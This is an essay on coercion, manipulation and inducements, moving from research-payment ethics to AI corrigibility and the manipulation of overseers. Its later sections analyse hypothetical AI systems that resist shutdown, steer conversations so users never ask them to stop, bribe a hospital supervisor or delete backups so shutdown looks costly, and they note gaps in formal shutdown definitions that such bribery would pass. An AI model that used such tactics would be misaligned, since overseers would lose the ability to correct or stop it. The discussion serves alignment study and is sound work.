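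They use a different test for manipulation that falls short of coercion, which is whether the manipulator puts pressure on what he "presumes to be the manipulable features" of the other person's motivation. Rudinow similarly thinks that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness. On both accounts, the manipulator's belief about his target can be false. A salesman who thinks his customer can't bear to look mean, and tries to exploit this, is trying to manipulate her even if she doesn't mind looking mean.

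Another difficulty is that some incentives are hard to resist because they are so good. A scientist offered her ideal job may find it unthinkable to refuse, though nobody has treated her badly. Faden and Beauchamp can explain this by saying that she welcomes the offer, but a corrupt official may welcome a bribe just as much. Noggle's 2025 account explains the scientist's case better. On that account, manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and she does not go against her own judgement when she takes the job. To apply this account, the influencer would need to know what the target thinks is best, which may differ from what the target most wants at that moment.

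But weakness of will doesn't seem to explain all pressure. The patient who agrees to take a drug because refusing would upset his doctor might think, quite calmly, that staying on good terms with the doctor matters more than his doubts about the drug. He would then be following his own judgement, and the doctor would have influenced him by making refusal less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation treats it as an open question whether Noggle's claim about weakness of will is convincing, and cites a discussion by Shlomo Cohen.

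Mandava and Millum's idea of "motivational manipulation", which is close to Noggle's view, is getting people to act on desires that they would, on reflection, reject as reasons for the action. For example, a member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting the movement, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. Sebastian, by contrast, gives to charity when someone asks him in front of his colleagues, because he wants them to think him generous. He would have preferred not to be asked there, but on reflection he does value his reputation, so this isn't motivational manipulation. Mandava and Millum would object only if the person asking had lured him into the room with a false promise of cake. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know each person's idealised desires, not just how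 strongly they felt the pressure.

### Paying volunteers in medical research

Doctors who run clinical trials often pay volunteers, and ethics committees worry that the payment may be an "undue inducement", an offer attractive enough to corrupt the decision to take part. *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research* explains that Canadian rules recommend that incentives not be "so large or attractive as to encourage reckless disregard of risks". Christine Grady argues that large sums meant simply to entice people can distort their judgement and push them to deceive. For example, a volunteer might hide an illness that would disqualify him.

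These problems are separate, and some can be solved without changing the payment. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports the view that even high payments are acceptable if researchers deal with each problem in another way and the study is otherwise ethical. For example, a clinic could check medical records instead of relying on volunteers' own accounts, and keep a shared register to stop people from joining several trials at once.

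*Empirical Assessment of Whether Moderate Payments Are Undue or Unjust Inducements for Participation in Clinical Trials* (Halpern and colleagues, 2004) tested whether money makes people misjudge risks. The researchers described hypothetical drug trials to 126 patients with high blood pressure, varying the risks and offering between $100 and $2,000. Patients were more willing to join when the pay was higher and less willing when the risks were greater, but higher pay didn't make them significantly less sensitive to the risks.

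Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, then tested real payments. They invited 654 smokers to join a trial on giving up, and randomly offered them nothing, $200 or $500. In these groups, 22, 36 and 47 per cent agreed. For another trial, of a programme to get patients walking, they offered 642 people nothing, $100 or $300, and the money made no clear difference, with 45, 48 and 43 per cent agreeing. The researchers did not find in either trial that payment weakened the link between how risky people thought the trial was and whether they joined. This is good evidence that moderate sums don't stop people from weighing risk, but neither trial was very dangerous, and $500 would not tempt everyone.

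Large payments may even make people more cautious, as work by Cryder and colleagues cited in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* suggests. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, a study of healthy volunteers in early drug trials, offers an explanation. Volunteers are likely to treat higher pay as a sign of greater danger, although researchers mostly set the pay to get people to agree to stay in the clinic. In Enoch's terms, a payment can create a reason to join while seeming to point out a reason against joining. If the trial is safe, the volunteer has drawn a false conclusion from an honest offer, so the researchers should explain what the money is for.

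Ezekiel Emanuel's reply doesn't depend on what volunteers believe. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee must check that its risks are reasonable and that the researchers have done what they can to reduce them. If the committee does its job, a volunteer who joins for the money hasn't accepted an unreasonable risk. This replaces a question about each volunteer's desires with a judgement about what is worth risking. But a risk that is reasonable for most people may be unreasonable for a particular person, such as a violinist who might lose some feeling in her fingers. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* claims only that the risks are not unreasonable for most people.

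Committees could try to protect the exceptions by keeping payments low. *Compensation for cures* objects that committee members probably don't know a volunteer well enough to make that choice for them. Money may sometimes lead people to discount risks in a way they would reject if they were thinking clearly, but the experts who set the payment are unlikely to judge this better than the volunteers. The committee is like the adviser who doesn't know how much weight Ann gives to safety. It can still tell the violinist about the risk to her fingers, even if it doesn't know her profession.

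Ruth Grant and Jeremy Sugarman, in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004), consider incentives harmless in most research. They think an incentive may become a problem under some conditions, for example when the volunteer depends on the researcher, when the risks are very high, or when the research is degrading. They also worry when a volunteer objects to the study so strongly that only a large payment will get them to agree, and when that objection is one of principle. A researcher can check for dependence and danger without studying anyone's values, but has to know what the volunteer believes to notice that a payment overcame a religious objection to the use of fetal tissue.

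According to Mandava and Millum, an ordinary offer of payment respects a volunteer's autonomy, and some of the worst pressure on volunteers involves no money. In their example, Dr Khan is struggling to fill a trial. A colleague advises him to make patients wait outside his office, as if seeing him were a privilege, and then to ask them to enrol while he sits behind his desk in a white coat and stethoscope. The colleague expects this to work because these patients don't like to say no to doctors. Mandava and Millum think such manipulation disrespects patients but doesn't always invalidate their consent, and that a valuable study might justify it if there were no better way to recruit.

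### Purpose, character and relevance

In *Strings Attached* (2012), Ruth Grant argues that we should see incentives as a form of power, not only of trade. She proposes judging them by whether their purpose is legitimate, whether people respond to them voluntarily, and how they affect the character of everyone involved. A school that pays children to read has a good purpose, but the scheme might still be bad if the children come to think that people read only for money. To judge the scheme, the school needs to know how the payments will change what the children care about, as well as whether they want the money.

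Her standards help to explain what is wrong with bribing a judge, but there is a more direct explanation. The judge has to decide whether the defendant broke the law, and the money has no bearing on that. It may give the judge an excellent reason to announce a verdict without supporting the verdict itself. Kiener describes a similar idea in work on blackmail. Someone may be entitled to report a man's crimes to the police, but if they threaten to do so unless he joins a clinical trial, they have connected two unrelated things.

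To apply this test, the influencer needs to know what the other person has to decide, but not what that person wants. The law determines the question a judge has to decide, and the job determines a safety inspector's. The test is less useful outside such roles. Frank has to decide whether washing Mudit's car is worth his afternoon, and twenty dollars plainly bears on that. But the robber's gun also bears on whether to hand over a wallet. When people are deciding what to do with their own money or time, we need another test alongside relevance, such as one based on rights.

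### The same $5,000

Suppose a company needs two independent reviewers, Dan and Erin, to approve a medical device. Both object that its battery may overheat. The company privately offers each of them $5,000 to drop the objection. The least Dan would accept is $1,000, and the least Erin would accept is $50,000. Daniel Lyons calls this amount a person's "minimum transfer price". The offer is $4,000 above Dan's price and $45,000 below Erin's.

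Suppose these prices accurately reflect how much Dan and Erin want the money and how much they care about their objections. On a proportionalist Humean theory, Dan then has more reason to accept the offer than to refuse it, and Erin has more reason to refuse. An externalist would say that if the battery might burn a patient, both reviewers have strong reason to keep objecting. The money also gives each of them some reason to accept, and that reason may be stronger for one of them if that person could do more good with it.

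A test of how easily each reviewer can refuse would probably count against the offer to Dan but not the offer to Erin, although the company sent them the same letter. If the company didn't know their prices, it couldn't tell which offer was improper. If it did, it could save money by offering Dan $1,001, which might be easier for him to turn down because it is only a dollar above his price. Yet Lyons suggested that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer gets much more than their own minimum while the other person gets hardly more than theirs. The smaller offer comes closer to meeting this condition, so it might put less pressure on Dan by the first test but more by Lyons's. Zimmerman adds that Lyons's criterion doesn't give a precise threshold, and that a person's price may change with circumstances.

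We can't tell from the prices why Dan and Erin hold out for different amounts either. Dan may owe three months' rent, or he may have decided the battery is almost certainly safe. Erin may be rich, or she may think lives are at stake. If Dan still believes he ought to object and takes the money in a moment of weakness, his case fits Noggle's account of pressure. If he thinks paying his rent matters more than a tiny risk to strangers, it doesn't. An offer of $60,000 to Erin might worry Grant and Sugarman most, because it could overcome a principled objection.

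The relevance test gives the same result for both reviewers. Paying Dan or Erin has no bearing on whether the battery overheats, so the company shouldn't offer either of them $5,000 or $60,000 to approve the device. It could spend $5,000 on a better battery or an independent test of the current one, which might answer their objection regardless of the price they would have taken to drop it. It could also pay them $5,000 each for their time, as long as the fee doesn't depend on whether they approve the device.

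### Desires, rights and value

The tests depend on different kinds of fact, and a few depend on more than one.

| Test | What the verdict mainly depends on | What the influencer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, when the baselines differ | The target's desires | Which course of events the target prefers |
| Wertheimer | Rights | What the target is entitled to, and whether there is a reasonable alternative |
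| Olsaretti | Objective value | Whether refusing would leave the target's basic needs unmet |
| Faden and Beauchamp | The target's desires | Whether this person welcomes the offer and can easily refuse it |
| Kligman and Culver, on coercion | What any rational person could resist | Which incentives rational people could refuse |
| Noggle (2025), on pressure | The target's own judgement | Whether the target would be acting against it |
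| Emanuel, on research | Objective value | Whether the risks are reasonable |
| Grant | Partly the target's desires and partly objective value | Whether the purpose is good, the choice is voluntary and anyone's character will suffer |
| Relevance to the decision | The purpose of the decision | What the target has to decide |

This sorting is mostly independent of the dispute about reasons. A Humean can accept Wertheimer's test, because the claim that every reason depends on some desire doesn't imply that people lose their rights when somebody else has no desire to respect them. An externalist can accept Faden and Beauchamp's test, perhaps because it is worth letting people live by their own values even when those values are mistaken. Both can accept that a bribe has no bearing on what a verdict should be.

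The theory of reasons matters more to Kligman and Culver's standard, because it affects what rational people could refuse. It may also affect what counts as a reasonable alternative in Wertheimer's test. Even Olsaretti's list and Emanuel's judgements of risk don't require externalism, since a view about what is good for people isn't a view about what gives them reasons.

As Kiener explains, Michael Garnett thinks that talk of coercion sometimes concerns a wrong that one person does to another, and sometimes how bad it is for someone to have so few options that they must accept a dire offer. A volunteer who joins a trial because she can't otherwise pay for food may be in a bad position even if the researchers have treated her fairly.

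Suppose a judge cares only about money and would not come to care about justice however long he thought about it. On the simplest Humean theory, a large enough bribe may give him most reason to decide in the briber's favour. An externalist can say that the defendant's innocence still gives him a stronger reason to refuse. Humeans and externalists can agree that nobody should offer him the bribe.

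## AI systems that must not manipulate their overseers

When an overseer is deciding whether to shut down an AI system, the system may be able to influence the decision by arguing, by choosing what the overseer sees, or by offering something in return. Researchers who want AI systems to accept correction have tried to say which of these kinds of influence to rule out. Some have concluded that nobody can do this without first working out what people value.

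### Why obedience is not enough

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes the standard description of a corrigible system from *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015). Such a system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

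The ban on manipulation exists because a system can avoid shutdown without disobeying anyone. A system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it keeps running, so a capable one may have an incentive to resist being turned off. Carey and Everitt give the example of a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could open a new chat window and carry on when the person asks it to stop, or it could shape the conversation so that the person never asks. A rule requiring only obedience would forbid the first tactic but allow the second.

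Developers can't solve this by forbidding all influence. An overseer often depends on the system for information about the system's faults, and a system that withheld this information to avoid influencing anyone would be less safe.

### The valet and the photograph albums

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the best pictures of him on top. This would clearly be manipulative. It would be better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to judge his grandnephews by.

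Armstrong then gives three harder versions of the case. In the first, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. The valet has to decide whether to coax him. In the second, the billionaire may be going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was. In the third, the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could get him to care about administrative costs, animals, health or his own community, and any of these would fit his current values.

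The argument that Armstrong draws from these cases goes roughly as follows:

1. Some methods of influence are clearly manipulative, such as tricks, threats and slanted information, and an AI system could learn to avoid them.
2. A sufficiently persuasive system could bring people to the same place by gentle and agreeable methods that appear on no list.
3. A useful ban on manipulation must therefore concern outcomes. It has to compare what the system has led a person to do, believe or value with some idealised version of what that should have been.
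4. To make this comparison, the system has to work out what the person truly values.

Armstrong adds that if a system could do that, it might as well pursue those values directly. He allows that it might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, and he thinks weaker kinds of corrigibility can be useful while people are still learning to build safe systems.

The third step assumes something like a theory of idealised desires. An externalist could accept the step but would compare the outcome with what is worth valuing, so the system would need a theory of value as well as facts about the billionaire. On either theory, a test of outcomes seems to miss some manipulation. Gorin's Dr Rasmussin may have led his patient to the right decision about her treatment, but he still manipulated her. The test could also classify honest help as manipulation, since a billionaire who sees a fair selection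 of photographs may still make a foolish will.

The first version of the case doesn't support the fourth step either. To make a fair selection, the valet needs a list of things that might matter to the billionaire, but he doesn't need to know how much weight the billionaire gives each one. The same was true of the adviser who wrote a summary for Ann and Ben. The charity version is better evidence for Armstrong, because there the valet's teaching determines what goes on the list.

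### What the system is trying to do

Armstrong's post criticised an approach to AI safety that Paul Christiano had proposed. Christiano replied in the comments that we don't have to define corrigibility by a list of forbidden methods or by long-term outcomes, and can instead ask what the system is trying to achieve. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowing it, Christiano would say no, however pleasant the conversation was.

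Christiano suggested a test in which the user asks the system what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe some claim, the user can say that this isn't welcome, and the system will change its behaviour. If it lies, the user can ask related questions, and it will have to invent more and more lies to stay consistent. Christiano thinks the system is therefore either behaving corrigibly or constructing an elaborate deception, with nothing in between. This is also why he expects small faults to correct themselves, since a roughly corrigible system will help its user notice where it falls short.

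Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead someone with truthful answers. A valet who was steering the billionaire could say that he was doing his best to help him write his will. Armstrong also thought the test helped little when the system has to work out the user's preferences, as in the charity case. Another commenter answered that the system's motive can settle even that case. The valet is helping if he emphasises administrative costs because he knows the billionaire is frugal, but not if he does so because it makes charities easier for the valet to compare. The commenter added that the valet would ideally describe the different ways the billionaire might be convinced and ask which he would endorse.

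Christiano's test doesn't depend on a theory of reasons. It relies on what users want done to their own beliefs and values, which is close to Ashton and Franklin's proposal about preferences over preferences. Users don't have to be right about what is worth valuing, and the system doesn't have to know what is. An externalist could accept the test as a way of respecting people who may be mistaken.

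Wei Dai objects that a system could pass the test and still do harm. Suppose the AI openly says that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, the user probably ought to value something they don't value now, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. It is completely honest, but it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still end up with the wrong values.

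Dai also asked whether the system should be corrigible to the users as they were at the start or as they are now. Nothing would correct the AI in the first case once it had convinced the users of something wrong, and in the second the standard would change whenever the AI changed their minds. Christiano chose the current users. He wants the system to influence their values in the way they want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected normally. He doesn't expect any AI to remove the risk of moral error. Dai replied that many people have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the change, and small errors could add up.

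Christiano pointed out that values also drift without AI. He thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have had a larger effect on people's values than AI will, and nobody endorsed that effect in advance. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that either kind of drift is harmless.

Dai's objection requires that people can be wrong about what to value. An externalist accepts that they can be, and so does a Humean who idealises desires. A Humean who counts only present desires can't say that the user's new values are mistaken, only that the user wouldn't have approved of them earlier.

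### A formal definition

Carey and Everitt tried to define the matter precisely for the case of shutdown. Let *H* = 0 mean that the person asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 that the system, along with any other systems it has set up, shuts down. Let *U* be the person's utility, with zero as a neutral level. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient, which means that P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the person asks for shutdown, for whatever reason, the system shuts down.
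2. It ensures that the person is vigilant. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
3. It is cautious, which means that E[*U* if *S* = 0] ≥ 0. People can always shut it down without ending up below the neutral level.

The third condition is needed because a system could obey every request and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero, the neutral level. Whenever letting the system continue would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and the system complies. The person can therefore expect to do at least as well as under shutdown, and caution guarantees that the expected utility of shutdown is at least zero.

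Carey and Everitt first say that a corrigible system must not "inappropriately" influence its overseer. Their definition replaces that word with vigilance, and they admit that this leaves some manipulation out. The definition covers threats, lies and omissions that a system might use to avoid shutdown. But a system could still influence the person's mood, preferences or other instructions if it did enough good to make up for it. In their example, it cures cancer and also manipulates the person into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. The definition also concerns only what the system does, whereas Soares and colleagues forbade attempts to manipulate. Carey and Everitt defend this choice by arguing that behaviour is easier to test than intentions.

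Another of Carey and Everitt's results bears on whether an honest persuader needs a model of the other person's values. They call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be best for the user. A chatbot could meet this condition even if it manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. Such a chatbot has an excellent model of the user's values and still manipulates the user. It serves the user badly if what the user wants changes to simply being obeyed. In their model, its expected utility is then −1, while shutting it down would have given 0.

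The definition is neutral between theories of reasons. A Humean can take *U* to measure how well things go by the person's desires, and an externalist can take it to measure how good the outcome is for them. Someone still has to specify *U*, because the definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to it. Carey and Everitt recognise that this is awkward, because developers who could write down a person's true utility could build a system to maximise it, and corrigibility was meant to protect people from mistakes in specifying that utility. They suggest approximations that require less knowledge. Systems could explain the consequences of their plans, AI advisers could debate those plans in front of the overseer, and developers could train systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

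### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that no definition of manipulation will work. People's goals are partly unsettled and change with what people hear and experience. He therefore sees no principled line between the good way a counsellor changes someone's goals and the bad way a manipulator does.

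Byrnes thinks we intuitively distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by asking whose free will an action comes from. If somebody lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we attribute the press to the liar. This treats a person's will as the start of a causal chain. But people's deepest wants have causes too, and a system that could predict those wants well might model people as machinery that responds to a push. Byrnes adds that we tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it. People who become good at influencing others usually use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership, and he expects that an AI with other goals could do the same.

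One reply was that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. One agent tells another something false or partial, and the second acts on it in a way that serves the first's preferences. This description covers the liar and the button, but not an honest speaker who changes what someone cares about.

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms suggested discouraging manipulation by penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He called this a stopgap, because it would also discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who wanted to learn. Byrnes, who quotes the proposal, objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. Telling someone that the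 shop is closed changes their plan to go there, but not their terminal values. Telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs, which the penalty should prevent. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still sees no way to build the distinction into the brain-like AI systems he works on.

The proposal uses a person's desires only as a baseline for measuring change, so it assumes no theory of what gives people reasons, but it fits some theories badly. Williams thought that someone who comes to care about something by imagining it vividly may be deliberating soundly, and the stories about pigs could have this effect. If pigs matter whatever anyone thinks of them, an externalist would say that the penalty discourages the AI from showing people a reason they have. The baseline is also a problem. If the AI had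 done nothing, the person might have spent the evening listening to propaganda, and the comparison would then count their resistance to it as a change the AI had caused.

A commenter describes another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center, a research group, which avoids relying on a single baseline. The AI asks how a person's future selves would judge an action, including the selves that would result from the other actions it might take. Suppose it could show someone an irresistibly persuasive advertisement for turning the world into paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but most of the other selves would never have seen it and would be horrified, so the AI doesn't show it. This handles influence that wins approval only from the people it has changed, but the results depend on how the AI weighs the different selves. The commenter imagines a single experience that would make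 someone care more about cats relative to dogs, with nothing to push them the other way. If selves who had the experience and selves who never did count equally, the person's values would move about halfway.

In another reply, a commenter draws on the post *Legitimate Deliberation* to ask whether people would trust their own later opinions. Most people expect to defer to what they will think after studying a question, but not to what they will think after taking heroin, even though they know they would then want more of it. An AI should avoid causing changes that people regard the way they regard the effects of heroin. The commenter admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

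Several people thought Byrnes was asking for too much precision. One suggested telling an obedient AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, it would have to admit that it kept describing futures in a way that made ponies attractive, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter still worried that an AI could lead people by small steps until they no longer objected, even though they would have called the whole process manipulation if they had seen it from outside.

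A commenter's suggestion seems more promising. The AI could try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not try to affect their conclusion. Byrnes had rejected the idea that an AI should be indifferent to what people end up thinking, because it has to care whether they understand what it tells them. He wants an AI like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works hard to set them straight. The commenter's suggestion resembles Klenk's requirement that honest persuaders care whether their methods reveal reasons. It requires a model of what the listener wants only for choosing which arguments to explain, and both Humeans and externalists can accept it. An AI with one-sided evidence could still mislead people who understood that evidence perfectly, which was part of Dai's worry.

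Byrnes's argument assumes that only a person's goals could separate counsel from manipulation, so when those goals are unsettled, the distinction is too. One commenter disagreed, holding that counsel helps a person reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation leads them away from it. On this view, a parent who persuades a child to choose school over drugs is giving counsel, whatever the child wanted beforehand. An externalist can take this view, but developers would need to know what is good before they could train a system to follow it. Williams drew no sharp line between rational thought and conversion, so Byrnes's conclusion probably would not have surprised him, and he probably would not have thought that it made clear cases unclear.

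### What the developers' rules say

The companies that build these systems have had to write rules against manipulation without waiting for a definition of it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids Claude to convince people that something is true by bribing them or exploiting psychological weaknesses. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to Christiano's test, but Claude is supposed to apply it to itself.

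A copy of an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec on the Chinese site CSDN says that OpenAI won't allow people to use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 version left such commitments unchanged. They mainly concern what people do with the models, and the new version covers the models' own conduct towards overseers in a separate section. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), that section requires the model to remain corrigible and cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. The model must not hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. It has to assume that its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident, and if it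 disagrees with a decision, it should say so through legitimate channels where these exist.

The Spec also covers idealised desires. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. It can point out, for instance, that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This partly answers Armstrong, because the model uses its estimate of the user's considered values to decide what to mention, not what should happen.

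In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the Spec counts both placing the order without comment and refusing to place it as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. The model therefore doesn't have to know whether the user's reasons come from present desires or from the desires the user endorses. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

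### An offer to the overseer

Suppose Fay supervises an AI system that schedules operations at a hospital. She has found that it sometimes double-books operating theatres, and she is deciding whether it is safe enough to keep running. The system tells her, truthfully, that if she doesn't shut it down, it will write her application for a research grant she badly wants.

Humeans and externalists can agree that the offer of a grant gives Fay some reason to leave the system on. The offer contains no falsehood and doesn't disguise a bad reason as a good one. But the grant is irrelevant to whether the system is safe, so the offer fails the same test of relevance as paying the reviewers to approve a medical device.

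Under Anthropic's rule, the offer is an accurate appeal to self-interest but not a relevant one. The ban on bribery covers the offer less clearly because, read strictly, it concerns attempts to convince people that something is true, and Fay could take the grant application while still believing that the system is dangerous. The relevance condition therefore matters more here, as does the constitution's separate rule against undermining people's ability to shut the model down. OpenAI's rule against hiding and falsifying information doesn't cover the offer, because the system hides nothing. The rule against obstructing correction, even indirectly, seems to apply. So does the requirement to raise disagreements through legitimate channels, since a private reward isn't a way of raising a disagreement.

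Carey and Everitt's definition gives a less obvious result. Suppose that keeping the faulty system running has an expected utility of −2 for Fay, because she cares about the patients, and that shutting it down has an expected utility of 0. The grant application is worth +3 to her. For comparison, suppose the system makes no offer but has deleted the hospital's backup schedules, so that shutting it down would cause chaos with a utility of −5 for her.

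| What the system does | Fay's utility if she shuts it down | Fay's utility if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no offer | 0 | −2 |
| Offers the grant application | 0 | +1 |
| Deletes the backup schedules | −5 | −2 |

A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown if the system neither makes the offer nor deletes the schedules. If it does either, she need not ask. Deleting the schedules violates the condition of caution, because shutdown now leaves Fay below zero. The offer violates no condition, since the system would still obey her, she still meets the definition of vigilance, and shutdown leaves her no worse off than before. A definition that forbids a system to make shutdown worse, but not to make its survival more attractive, can therefore rule out threatening the overseer but allow bribing her.

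The result changes if *U* measures what matters to the hospital instead of what matters to Fay. The grant then adds nothing, so keeping the system running is still worth −2, and a vigilant overseer has to shut it down. To choose the right utility, the developers need to know what Fay's job is rather than what she wants.

The system can properly say some things in its own favour. If shutting it down tonight would leave tomorrow's operations without a schedule, it would be wrong to keep this from Fay. If the system had arranged this, what it told her would still be true, but arranging it would have been wrong. The system could also suggest that a nurse check every booking until engineers find the error. Like the bribe, that proposal gives Fay a new reason to keep the system running, but this reason concerns the danger she is worried about.

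Which facts are relevant depends on the question. If Fay were only deciding whether the system was worth its price, its ability to write grant applications for the staff would be a good point to mention. The only reason the system would need to know how much she wants the grant is to choose a bribe that would work.

### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

AI systems increasingly have this kind of information. The October 2026 Spec has a new section on how models should use memories of past conversations. According to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and should answer fully and accurately when they ask how it used what it knows. An overseer could use such answers to find out whether a system had chosen its arguments to suit her.

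Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personal information helps an AI persuade people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people who had no such facts. Without them, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people. Human debaters gained no clear advantage from the same facts.

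Much larger experiments found that personalisation had a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the average change in people's opinions. Further training for persuasiveness made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

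The difference may come partly from what the two teams compared. The 81 per cent figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, not with GPT-4 without the personal facts, and it is a change in odds, not percentage points. Age and party are also only rough guides to what someone cares about. In Moore and colleagues' small test, o3 seemed to gain much more from seeing people's actual values. But people also revealed their values in conversation, so a persuader that can talk to someone may not need information about them beforehand.

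None of these experiments involved an overseer deciding whether to shut down the system that was talking to her. Withholding Fay's personal details from the scheduling system would make it harder for the system to guess that she wants a grant, but would do little to stop it from persuading her with many confident claims about its safety record. She would have to check those claims against the hospital's own logs.
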